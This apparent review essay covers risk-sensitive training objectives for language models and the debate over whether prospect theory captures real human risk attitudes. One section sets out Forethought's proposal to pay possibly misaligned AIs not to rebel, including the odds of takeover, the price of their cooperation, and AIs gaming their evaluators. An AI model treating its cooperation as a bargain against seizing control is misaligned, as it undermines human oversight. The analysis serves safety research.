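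The main measured drawback was higher perplexity, meaning that the model assigned lower probability to ordinary text. On positive film reviews, perplexity was 47.4, compared with 44.3 under RLHF. Narrowing the tail from the worst 40% of answers to the worst 20% increased the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76, but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

The risk-averse model has another drawback that perplexity doesn't measure. One prompt is a scathing review that ends "The plot was stupid. The acting", and the model continues "was fantastic and I loved". The reward model gives this a high score because it measures only sentiment, but a person would find it a strange way to finish the review.

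Risk-averse RLHF also raised the average reward over all prompts, which is what ordinary RLHF tries to maximise. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it averaged 1.24, against 1.01 for RLHF, in a single run of each. If both methods had reached the best solution for their own objective, RLHF would have had the higher average. A model may learn more from low-reward answers in a short training run, or the risk-averse model may have moved further from its starting point. Training the ordinary RLHF model until its perplexity had risen by the same amount would help to distinguish between these explanations.

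Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model of 70 million parameters. Their main interest was a model whose users can set α themselves, but they also used risk-averse RLHF to train models with fixed values of α. They measured each model's average score over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of outcomes:

| | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
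| Harmlessness, worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Film reviews, worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Film reviews, worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

For harmlessness, training on the small tail was better by both measures. For film reviews, it scored lower over the worst 80%, as one would expect if concentrating on the tail worsens results elsewhere, but the gap of 0.10 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.16 over five runs. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the selection of the lowest rewards with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, using a small network to predict η for each prompt, which did better than selection in most cases.

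### Preference data and verifiable rewards

Tail measures can also apply to a model's drift from its reference model, rather than to the quality of its answers. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses them to limit this drift. An earlier method, TDPO, adds a penalty to DPO based on the average log ratio between the two models' next-token probabilities. The 2025 paper replaces that average with CVaR or the tilted loss at each step of the answer, so the penalty depends more on tokens whose log ratio is at one extreme. The penalty has no direct effect on harmful answers, which may be likely under the reference model.

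On a test of open-ended answers, with a correction for length, their better version won 55.7% of comparisons. The corresponding version of TDPO won 52.2%, KTO 50.2% and DPO 44.7%. These figures are hard to interpret in absolute terms because the paper names both an open model with 12 billion parameters and a version of GPT-4 as the opponent. The comparison with TDPO is still useful, since the two methods differ mainly in how they summarise drift.

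In mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers, the reward is usually 1 or 0, so a tail measure can't distinguish one wrong answer from another. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by grouping questions into bundles of five and scoring each bundle by its number of correct answers. It then gives extra weight to the worst fifth of bundles, normal weight to the middle three-fifths and none to the best fifth.

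Ren and colleagues are concerned more with learning than with disasters. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if all its answers are wrong. GRPO also tends to make the model's answers less varied early in training, which leaves fewer chances to find a new solution. They prove that their objective preserves more variety than training on the average reward does, under an assumption about how confident the model is on easy and hard questions.

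With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RiskPO averaged 46.7% on six difficult mathematics tests, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. The largest gains over DAPO were on the AIME competition, where RiskPO scored 33.3% and DAPO 26.6%, a difference of two questions out of 30. On two easier tests, RiskPO averaged 68.3%, only 0.5 points above DAPO. RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same average reward during training, but RiskPO did better on the low-scoring tail.

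Without bundling, the average on the easier tests fell to 65.8%, below GRPO's 66.6%. However, a bundle adds no information about a question that the model always gets wrong, because differences between bundles then come entirely from the other four questions. The method also makes every sampled answer outside the best fifth of bundles less likely, which may help with such questions by pushing the model to try something else.

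### What the tail leaves out

The main objection to tail measures is that they discard most of the data and most of what people care about. A developer who uses CVaR over the worst tenth would accept a sure loss of 49 to avoid M1, which loses nothing 95% of the time. Improvements to the other nine-tenths of cases have no value under this measure, even though most users will encounter those cases most of the time.

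Sometimes the best outcomes matter most. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes models that turn random noise into a finished sample step by step, using CVaR over the low-reward tail for safety and over the high-reward tail for novelty. If someone will look through a hundred candidates and keep one, the quality of the worst ninety hardly matters. In that case it makes sense to give the best outcomes extra weight, whether or not people naturally do so.

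Defenders of tail measures can reply with the same kind of mixture that competes with EHRM:

λ × average loss + (1 − λ) × CVaR

This is a spectral measure, so it is coherent. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, M1's risk is 27.5, while a model that always loses 50 still has a risk of 50. Every example keeps a weight of at least λ, so the adversary can no longer give the good cases zero weight.

Existing methods already keep much of the data. About 73% of the answers generated during training contributed to an update under the schedule Chaudhary and colleagues used for film reviews. Ren and colleagues' objective is an exact mixture of the average and CVaR, except that it drops the best fifth of bundles. The setting they report that comes closest to the exact mixture drops only the best tenth, and it scored 67.0% on the easier tests, compared with 68.3% for the standard version. This is weak evidence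 against putting the best outcomes back, because the difference is small and comes from a single model.

A mixture can also match human caution about M1. With 93% of the weight on the average and 7% on CVaR over the worst tenth, M1 is as bad as a sure loss of about 8, the median student's answer in 1992. People are thus much less concerned about this gamble than pure CVaR implies. If M1's probabilities are swapped, so that it loses 100 with probability 0.95, the same mixture gives about 95, whereas the median student said 84. A supporter of tail measures would not try to close that gap, because it comes from people's willingness to gamble when disaster is likely, which the proposal is meant to remove.

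## The case for choosing a risk attitude instead of copying one

A developer who uses CVaR must choose a tail fraction α, and one who mixes CVaR with the average must also choose a weight. The developer could choose these numbers to reproduce human answers, as with the mixture that gives the median student's sure loss of 8 for M1. But while a forecast can be wrong about how often a loss of 100 will happen, it is much less clear that someone can be wrong about how much risk to accept. If so, a patient deciding about surgery has no obligation to follow the answers of 25 graduate students. A model's risk attitude is then a design decision, and whoever bears the consequences has the best claim to make it.

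### A dial for the user

Fixed-level risk-averse RLHF trains a model for one value of α. A company that wants strict caution for medical advice and more freedom for fiction would need two models. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes α as an input along with the prompt. Training maximises

the average, over prompts and values of α, of CVaR(G) at that α.

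G is an answer's reward minus the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. The tail consists of the lowest scores, as in fixed-level risk-averse RLHF.

To find that tail, they turn Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula round, so that training maximises

η − E[(η − G)₊]/α.

The right threshold η depends on the prompt and on α, so a small neural network learns to predict it from both. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, and training moves the network's prediction towards the score that a fraction α of the answers fall below.

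The language model then learns from a modified score, η − (η − G)₊/α. Suppose α is 0.2 and the threshold η is 5. Answers with G = 9 and G = 6 both count as 5, an answer with G = 4 counts as 0, and one with G = 3 counts as −5. Points above the threshold add nothing, and each point below it subtracts five. At α = 0.9, each point below would subtract only about 1.1.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways of giving the model α. The simplest adds a line to the prompt, stating and explaining α. The other two freeze the original weights and add five sets of small corrections, either to the model's final layer or to its attention layers, which combine information from different words. A tiny network converts α into five proportions that add up to 1, and the model applies the corrections in those proportions. The corrections worked better than the line of text, and correcting the attention layers worked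 slightly better than correcting the final layer. In the smallest model, the attention corrections added about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time.

The training values of α were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the tests used values in between. For each test prompt, Liu and colleagues sampled 64 answers and averaged the lowest scores. These are the results for harmlessness, where higher is better:

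| | Pythia-70M, worst 20% | Pythia-70M, worst 80% | Pythia-2.8B, worst 20% | Pythia-2.8B, worst 80% | Llama-3.1-8B, worst 20% | Llama-3.1-8B, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α stated in the prompt, no training | 0.98 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 1.68 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Best of five fixed-α models | 8.48 | 9.16 | 8.53 | 9.21 | 8.59 | 9.27 |
| Separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 8.57 | 9.35 | 8.63 | 9.42 |
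| One model with α as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 8.61 | 9.38 | 8.68 | 9.44 |

The single model does about as well as models trained for each α. Its lead over the best of the five fixed models is never much more than one standard error, so the benefit is having one model instead of five. The single model did slightly better when a separate model judged the comparisons. On harmlessness, the best fixed model won only 42% to 47% of its comparisons with the single model, though the two were about even on film reviews and toxicity.

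The larger models add less support than they seem to. Liu and colleagues report 20 harmlessness scores for the fixed-α models. Compared with Pythia-70M, every score is exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B and 0.11 or 0.12 higher for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores that vary by about 0.2 between random seeds would not normally differ between models by such constant amounts. Someone should rerun the larger models with the published code before treating them as separate evidence.

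Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the model can fall short at values of α between the training values. The bound grows with the gap between neighbouring training values and with 1/α for the smallest training value. With a gap of 0.2 and a smallest α of 0.1, it is at least four times the range of possible scores, so it rules nothing out. The gap would have to be below 0.05 for the bound to be informative. The evidence that adjusting α works between the training values therefore comes from the experiments.

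Blending the outputs of two fixed models takes fewer resources to produce intermediate settings, but it scored only 7.20 on the worst 20% with Pythia-70M. Suppose a cautious model gives a harmless answer 98% of the time, a bold one gives a harmful answer 98% of the time, and each gives a balanced answer 1% of the time. An equal blend of their log-probabilities gives the balanced answer only about 5% of the time, even if a user with an intermediate risk attitude wants that answer.

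### What the dial buys

With Pythia-70M, raising the requested α from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the average harmlessness of the worst fifth of answers from 8.55 to 6.12, so the setting does affect the answers. The benefit to the user is less clear. Liu and colleagues argue that too much caution can make a model less helpful or less varied, but each of their tasks scores only one quality, such as harmlessness or positive sentiment. They would need to measure helpfulness at each setting to show that a user has a reason to choose a high α.

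One of their examples illustrates the problem. When a user asks how to make poison to kill their boss, the model at α = 0.2 refuses and suggests talking to the boss. At α = 0.8 it still calls the idea illegal, but adds that any attempt should have professional supervision. Liu and colleagues want each application's safety policy to determine which values of α are available. In high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, they recommend that developers limit users to a tested range and log their choices.

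They leave open how to choose α and note that the fields using CVaR do not seem to share one accepted procedure. Sometimes regulation sets the value, while energy planning researchers often try several values between 0.1 and 0.01. One suggestion is to estimate α from people's choices, but that would bring back the copying that an adjustable α was supposed to replace. The 1992 answers would also make α hard to estimate. The median student's sure loss of 8 for M1 corresponds to α = 0.625. No α fits the student's answer of 84 for the reversed gamble, which loses 100 with probability 0.95, because its CVaR is always at least 95.

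### Risk aversion through utility

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill also want developers to choose a risk attitude, but for the trained AI's preferences rather than for how training summarises its losses. They want AIs for which resources such as money and computing power have diminishing marginal utility. If such an AI turned out to be misaligned, with goals its developers did not intend, it might accept a modest payment instead of gambling on seizing control.

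Such an AI would choose $40 for sure over a half-chance of $100 and a half-chance of nothing, even though the gamble pays $50 on average. Suppose its utility is the square root of the money it receives. The sure $40 has a utility of √40, or about 6.3. The gamble has an expected utility of

0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5.

Since √25 is also 5, the gamble is worth a sure $25, and the AI would take any sure amount above that over the gamble. All its caution comes from the shape of the utility function. It uses the true probabilities and averages the utilities, so it satisfies the independence axiom and cannot show the Allais pattern.

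But a square root would not make the AI cautious enough. If it had a 50% chance of seizing the universe's resources, it would want at least a quarter of them guaranteed in exchange for cooperating, while a risk-neutral AI would want half. It would also take more risks as it grew richer. If it already had $10,000, it would choose the gamble over the $40.

Forethought therefore recommends constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, with the utility function

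u(w) = 1 − e^(−kw),

where w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future pay, and k sets how cautious it is. This utility never exceeds 1, however large the prize. The AI's current wealth also has no effect on its choices between gambles, because extra starting wealth shrinks all differences in utility by the same factor. With k = 0.01, the half-chance of $100 is worth about $38, so the AI still takes the $40. The same ranking of gambles would come from the tilted loss with t = k, if one counted wealth as a negative loss.

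### The price of cooperation

Suppose an AI with k = 0.01 and no wealth thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it. Even if success meant controlling the universe, the expected utility of rebelling would be no more than 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars has an expected utility of

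0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)),

which passes 0.5 when x is a little over $393. If the AI were certain of being paid, $70 would be enough. More generally, when the chance of a successful rebellion is p and the chance of payment is q, the offer must exceed

−100 × ln(1 − p/q).

The price stays low unless p is very close to q. Forethought calculates that, at an interest rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Developers could therefore pay far more than the minimum, which would help if they had misjudged the AI's attitude to risk. If copies of an AI didn't care about each other's pay, each copy would need its own wage, but even that would cost little compared with the value of its work.

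They would not need to hit k = 0.01 exactly either. With k = 0.000001, the AI is nearly risk neutral about gambles of $1,000, yet $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, would still buy its cooperation in the same situation. If k is too large, however, the AI starts to prefer small thefts. Given a choice between a 99% chance of stealing $10 and a 51% chance of receiving $394 honestly, it steals once k is above about 0.07.

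No payment works when p is at least as high as q. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI might be too sure of victory to make a deal. They hope to pay earlier, weaker AIs to reveal their misalignment and help with safety research. All of this assumes that an attitude learned from small gambles would carry over to enormous ones.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry most about work that is hard to evaluate, including safety research. An AI that works for pay has a reason to make its work look good to whoever checks it, but no reason to do better than the checks can detect. Thornley proposes deferring part of the pay. Developers would promise a bonus for work they approve of later, when they can judge it properly, so the AI would try to make that approval as likely as possible.

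This may work, but CARA limits how much risk a bonus can justify. An AI that is certain of a salary worth $800 already has a utility of 0.9997, so even an unlimited bonus could add only about 0.0003. The AI would still prefer to have the bonus, but it would not accept a one-in-2,000 risk of losing its salary to get it. For a bonus to justify much risk, developers would have to keep the AI's guaranteed pay small, but guaranteed pay also discourages rebellion.

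A risk-averse AI might also be less useful for running a business or coordinating a project, since both involve taking risks with resources. Thornley replies that the AI would be risk averse about its own resources, not its employer's. Fund managers are also cautious with their own money, and their employers design bonuses to make them less cautious with the fund's. If the AI maximizes expected utility, its employer can in principle arrange this easily by paying a fixed prize with a probability proportional to the project's profit. The AI's expected utility then rises linearly with expected profit, so it should run the project in a risk-neutral way. This would not work on an AI that distorted probabilities as people do.

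An AI might also abandon its risk attitude after reflecting on it. Forethought concedes that choosing a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe "might seem a little silly". Critics add that one copy of an AI could develop a more ambitious goal while working and pass it to others through shared memory. Thornley and MacAskill reply that CARA preferences seem stable under reflection. A CARA agent has a good reason not to make itself risk neutral, because it would then accept gambles that it now considers terrible.

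The argument for stability applies to an agent whose utility function is already settled. Thornley and MacAskill expect real AIs only to approximate CARA, with messy preferences that depend on the context. Such an AI might make its preferences more coherent by becoming more consistently cautious or by deciding that its caution was a mistake, and we can't tell from the argument which it would do.

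Some critics would prefer AIs that take risks, because a bold AI might rebel early and fail, while a cautious one may wait until it can win. They argue that a failed rebellion would give the world clearer evidence of danger than a deal made in a laboratory. Thornley replies that a rebellion dramatic enough to convince people would also have a real chance of success. He suggests giving a risk-averse AI money to spend as it likes and watching what it buys. If the AI was told to donate $1,000 but spent it on its own project, anyone with access could repeat the test. A failed takeover would probably still alarm more people, but the test is much safer.

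An AI that is cheap to satisfy might also be cheap for a rival to bribe, but under CARA the rival cannot make up for a lack of trust by promising more. Beyond about $500, a larger offer adds less than 0.01 to the AI's utility, so the AI's decision depends almost entirely on how likely it thinks each side is to pay. This favours the developer only while the AI trusts the developer more than the rival.

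### Matching the person who decides

Thornley and MacAskill chose a risk attitude that makes an AI safer to live with, whether or not it resembles anyone's own. In *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) argues that a system giving advice should match the risk attitude of the person who has to decide. The article appeared in *The Bridge*, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering. She separates information, which can be right or wrong and should be free of preferences, from recommendations, which can't be free of preferences and for which there is no "right" risk attitude.

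She works within expected utility and measures risk attitude by −U″(x)/U′(x), which is how sharply the utility function U bends relative to its slope. For CARA, this ratio is k at every level of wealth. Aligning a system then requires measuring both the ratio built into the system and the ratio of the person it advises. The two can differ because the designers did not know who would use the system, or because the system learned from decisions many people made in other circumstances.

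Paté-Cornell's first example is a woman whose mammogram and needle biopsy found no cancer, though some fuzziness remained in the image. An AI system recommended a surgical test. The woman considered herself less risk averse than the system, got a second medical opinion and declined the test. Twenty-five years later she was free of cancer, and Paté-Cornell writes that the decision turned out to be right.

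A good outcome is weak evidence that a decision was right, since most people with a small risk of cancer do not have it. The patient also knew her family history and wanted to avoid the pain and possible infection of surgery, so a difference in risk attitude was only one possible reason for her to disagree with the system. To isolate the effect of risk attitude, suppose there is a 5% chance of an undetected cancer that counts as a loss of 100, and a test that would remove this risk counts as a sure loss of 7. The risk is as bad as a sure loss of 8.2 for a patient with k = 0.01, who should therefore have the test, but only 6.4 for a patient with k = 0.005, who should decline it.

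Both patients are right by their own standards, and a system that only recommends the test hides the assumption its advice depends on. Paté-Cornell wants patients to have better access to such assumptions, because most people may not distinguish the facts in a recommendation from the preferences built into it. Here, the system could report the 5% and explain that the advice changes when k is about 0.007, though a patient would need that number explained in everyday terms.

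Paté-Cornell's other examples show that the right risk attitude can change with events. A racing skipper can specify one before the start and want a different one when a competitor pulls ahead. An officer in charge of autonomous drones may want to delay a counterattack to leave time for diplomacy, so she argues that commanders must be able to stop the system. But she notes that this ability could make the drones less effective against an enemy whose drones react at once.

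### When the people affected disagree

Paté-Cornell also imagines a self-driving car with a knob for the passenger's risk aversion. She asks who would be liable if the car crashed while the knob was at a risky setting. That setting would also endanger pedestrians and other drivers, who have no control over it. Matching the passenger's risk attitude is therefore a different aim from matching the attitudes of everyone at risk.

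With a language model too, the user who asks for poison chooses α, while the boss has more to lose. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán write in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) that an AI agent needs to be aligned with users, developers and society. These parties may have different attitudes to risk. In Thornley and MacAskill's proposal, the developer's choice of k affects everyone who would suffer from a rebellion. It may also affect the AI, if future AIs have interests that matter morally, a possibility Forethought takes seriously.

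Averaging the attitudes does not remove the conflict. Suppose the two patients belonged to a group that had to choose one policy for both, and each faced the same 5% risk, which a protective measure could remove at a sure loss of 7 each. With the average k of 0.0075, the risk is as bad as a sure loss of 7.2, so the group chooses protection. The bolder member then loses 7 to avoid a risk that, to them, was only as bad as a sure loss of 6.4. Following the bolder member would save each of them 7, but leave the cautious one with a risk as bad as a sure loss of 8.2. If the most cautious person always decides, one very anxious member can impose unlimited losses on everyone else.

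Limiting the range of risk attitudes that users can choose from is a partial answer. Users can choose freely where the consequences fall mostly on themselves, and the limits protect other people. But someone has to set the limits, and a person who expects to be harmed by the system will want tighter ones than a person who expects to benefit from it.

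## Whether people have a risk attitude that a model could copy

Setting limits for a whole population would be easier if most people had similar attitudes to risk. Human risk is based on the assumption that they do, because its weights approximate a curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to the answers of 25 students. That curve is worth copying only if it also describes other people, holds when the questions are asked differently, and reflects what people want rather than a miscalculation. It must also apply to a model's mistakes, not just to money.

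### How well the 1992 results hold up

The broad pattern of choices that prospect theory predicts is secure. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 choices with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. About 94% of the items replicated, with somewhat smaller effects. But participants only chose between two gambles in each item, so the results support the direction of the theory's predictions but are little evidence of how steep its curves are.

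The steepness comes from a more delicate procedure. In 1992 a computer showed each gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student accepted or rejected each amount. A second list, covering a narrower range, refined the answer. Each published parameter is a separate median, so together they may not describe any actual student.

Many later papers estimate only some of the parameters or borrow them from earlier studies. To correct this, Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, estimated the full set from undergraduates and MBA students who faced real losses. Most subjects treated a loss out of money they had just received as a smaller payment, so the reference point did not affect their choices. A model with rank-based weights and no reference point described the choices best. This gives mild support to human risk, which also leaves out the reference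 point.

Estimates of loss aversion vary more. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of about 1.96, not far below the 1992 estimate of 2.25. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2024) refitted prospect theory to the raw data of published experiments and got 1.31. A developer who wanted to give KTO a human degree of loss aversion would weight bad answers almost twice as heavily as good ones using the first figure, but only 31% more heavily using the second.

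### One person, several attitudes

Even a correct average would be a poor guide if each person's risk attitude depended on the test. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking, including questionnaires, paid gambling tasks and reports of risky habits such as smoking. The questionnaires pointed to a common trait, which was stable in the 109 people retested after six months, but they agreed only weakly with the paid tasks. *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six kinds of paid task and found that people's CPT parameters were inconsistent across tasks.

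So people may well have a lasting disposition towards risk, but the weighting curve comes from observing their bets, the kind of measurement that captures it least reliably. A developer who wants to know which of two users is more cautious might do better to ask them than to fit a curve to their bets.

People's choices also depend on how they learn the odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked people to choose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is close to the choice between M2 and M1. Among people who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss. Another group saw no odds and instead pressed buttons to sample both options as often as they liked. Only 28% of this group took the sure loss.

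Small samples explain part of the gap. People typically made about 15 draws in all, and someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Most users likewise learn about a model's failures by using it, so they may give a rare failure too little weight. The 1992 curve instead describes people who have read the odds. The idea of a human-aligned objective does not determine which of these two groups a developer should copy.

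### Lotteries without risk

More fundamentally, the answers may not express an attitude to risk at all. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, showed people sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 that held $25 and 10 that held nothing. The lottery version would pay the contents of one box chosen at random. The "deterministic mirror" would pay the total of all the boxes divided by 100, which is always $22.50 in this example. Subjects said what sure amount each version was worth to them. Any answer may be right for the lottery, since it depends on taste, but any answer other than $22.50 for the mirror is a mistake.

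M1's mirror would have 95 empty boxes and 5 that each cost $100, and it would cost exactly $5. The median student's $8 is a defensible price for avoiding the gamble, but anyone who pays $8 to avoid the mirror overpays by $3.

In Oprea's main experiment, 184 subjects recruited online valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. They overvalued a 10% share of $25 and undervalued a 90% share, much as they did when 10% and 90% were the chances of winning it. The pattern reversed for losses, as it does with risk. Across all such tasks, the pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

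Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. One lottery was a coin toss that lost $10 or won some larger amount. If the larger amount is $15, the mirror pays the average of the two outcomes, $2.50, for certain, yet subjects tended to turn down mirrors like this.

People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from the average with lotteries (correlation 0.62). Oprea classed 59% of subjects as showing the pattern at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries. A pure attitude to risk would produce the pattern in lotteries alone, but only 14% of subjects showed this.

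He concludes that much of what looks like probability weighting is a shortcut people take when something is laborious to value. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 changed little, so arithmetic itself does not seem to be the obstacle. Eliciting the values differently changed them about four times as much as removing the risk did. With 113 university students and stakes five times as high, the pattern was weaker in both versions. In this group, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

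If Oprea is right, EHRM copies a mistake. People may take a shortcut because they find it hard to combine 100 boxes into one figure, but a training program averages a million losses exactly and doesn't need one.

### Guessing and misunderstanding

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the experiment's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and attributed its results to a confusing design. Three-quarters of the subjects had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the remaining quarter, the median valuation of a mirror was its exact payment, while the median valuation of a lottery followed prospect theory.

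Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. About 3% did so in earlier studies. Among Oprea's subjects who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% still gave incoherent answers.

Confusion can imitate prospect theory. Suppose a fifth of the subjects pick a random amount between $0 and $25 and the rest give the exact average. The mean value of a 10% chance of $25 is then

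0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50,

as if the chance were 18%. A 90% chance comes out at $20.50, as if it were 82%. No one in this group distorts a probability, yet a curve fitted to the means would have the familiar shape. Guessing could also produce the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, since someone who guesses at one probably guesses at the other.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach, and that errors fell sharply as subjects worked through them. He also objects to relying on medians. Among subjects with no comprehension errors, the mean values of the mirrors still depart from the exact payment in the direction of prospect theory. About 75% of the departures are in that direction, and the correlation with lotteries remains.

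This does not rule out guessing. In the eight tasks that make up the fourfold pattern, about 83% of random amounts fall on the side of the exact payment that prospect theory predicts, because most of the scale lies on that side. The mean can therefore deviate in the predicted direction even if a few subjects guess and the others answer exactly.

By the same reasoning, the older results are somewhat protected against guessing. The $8 for M1's gamble is a median, so a handful of guessers would hardly have changed it.

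Choices between two options are a cleaner test, because guessing pulls the results towards 50% rather than towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. The evidence from them is mixed. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Data Colada reports an experiment by George Wu that found large differences between the two. Wu's subjects took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors. However, only about half of them preferred a 10% chance of a prize to receiving its average value for certain, and a person who overweights small chances should clearly prefer the chance.

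### When people know that there is no risk

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, several experiments with more than 4,000 people. Subjects chose between a sure amount and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in half the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who went by the average would choose the sure amount 50% of the time. In the riskless version, the second option paid p × $30 for certain.

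| Share choosing the sure amount (%) | With risk | Without risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 76 | 64 |
| Subjects first filled in a table of each option's payments | 74 | 55 |
| Oprea-style display | 78 | 60 |
| Oprea-style display with a reminder that there is no risk | 76 | 53 |
| Oprea-style display, subjects with no comprehension errors | 81 | 49 |

In the right-hand column, anything other than 50% is a systematic mistake. Subjects were equally cautious in every version with risk. In the versions without risk, their caution mostly disappeared once they understood that there was no risk. The tables that subjects filled in show why. In the 12% of riskless tasks where subjects described an option as risky, they chose the "safe" amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the other riskless tasks.

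With the reminder, subjects still picked the smaller payment in 27% of riskless tasks, but these errors were no longer biased towards the sure amount. In one experiment, 82% of subjects said they had made calculations in the riskless tasks, compared with 48% in the risky ones.

Bernheim and colleagues therefore deny that errors in mirrors imply errors in lotteries, but they do not show that the risky choices were good. Their checks for misunderstanding missed many mistakes in the riskless tasks and may have missed some in the risky tasks too.

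Their gambles also involved only gains, while human risk depends on how people weigh rare losses. The best evidence on rare losses is still the quarter of Oprea's subjects who made no comprehension errors. At the median, they gave unlikely losses extra weight in the gambles but priced the riskless mirrors exactly. So people probably do dislike a small chance of a large loss by more than its average. How much more is unclear, because the size of the effect depends heavily on how people are asked.

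### A description or a standard

Defenders of prospect theory can accept that the pattern is irrational. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding and argues that it supports the theory. Kahneman and Tversky took their ideas partly from perception, where people respond more to changes in brightness or temperature than to absolute levels, so Kahneman and Tversky would have expected similar patterns without risk. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada*, denies that he rejects prospect theory and points out that it has always been a descriptive theory.

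This narrows the dispute a good deal for economists. It does not help a developer who wants to train on the curve, because Wakker and Oprea both regard the pattern as irrational. Wakker mentions a method he published with Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto in 2001, which uses prospect theory to remove the distortions from people's choices and estimate what they would want without them. A developer could do the same with feedback on a model by fitting the weighting curve to users' choices, removing it, and training on what remains, which is close to the opposite of EHRM.

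A defender of EHRM could reply that if a rare failure troubles users more than its effect on average loss warrants, they may put more trust in a model that avoids it, even if their reaction is a mistake. This is a reasonable commercial argument, but it makes the objective a prediction of how people will react to models, which requires data on those reactions.

### From money to mistakes

The papers that proposed human risk, KTO and Humanline contain no such data. Wakker's point about perception gives some reason to expect a curve of similar shape for outcomes other than money, because a failure rate of 5% is also a proportion. But if the curve has that shape because people handle proportions poorly, it will carry over as an error.

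We might also expect people's attitudes to risk to differ between laboratory experiments with money and model errors, because a laboratory subject bears the loss personally, while a developer chooses losses for other people. Financial losses also have a unit that everyone understands, whereas the harm from a wrong label can range from a moment's annoyance to a missed tumour.

Text quality has no unit, so an experimenter would have to build a scale for it while also measuring how readers weight probabilities. Suppose a reader thinks that a dull answer for certain is exactly as bad as a 5% chance of a harmful answer and a 95% chance of a good one. Under expected utility, the dull answer lies 5% of the way from good to harmful. If the reader instead gives a 5% chance a weight of 11%, the dull answer lies 11% of the way. One such comparison can't show which account is right. To find out, the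 experimenter must use the same three answers, and others between them, in gambles at several probabilities.

### Reading a risk measure from behaviour

Another approach is to infer people's risk measures from their actions. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) tried this with people in a driving simulator, who followed a car that made random manoeuvres. Their method assumes that each driver's risk measure is coherent, and so corresponds to a set of probability distributions. Each observed action rules out some of the possible sets, so the estimate becomes more precise with more observations. The fitted measures predicted the drivers' actions better than a model based only on average loss.

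The method can recover a wide range of attitudes, from indifference to risk to concern with only the worst case. It cannot recover the inverse-S curve of prospect theory, because that curve does not give a coherent risk measure. If the method predicts drivers' behavior better than the average would, that is evidence that they are cautious. But it can't show whether they also have the human habit of betting on lucky outcomes, because the method assumes they don't.

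Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, fit CPT itself. Two agents have to leave a room through assigned doors without colliding. From their paths, the algorithm estimates each agent's rewards, how many steps ahead the agent reasons about the other, and the parameter of its weighting curve. It recovered the rewards more accurately than a method that ignored risk. But the agents were simulations that followed the same model the algorithm was fitting. The test shows that the algorithm works if people behave like the model, but it didn't examine whether they do.

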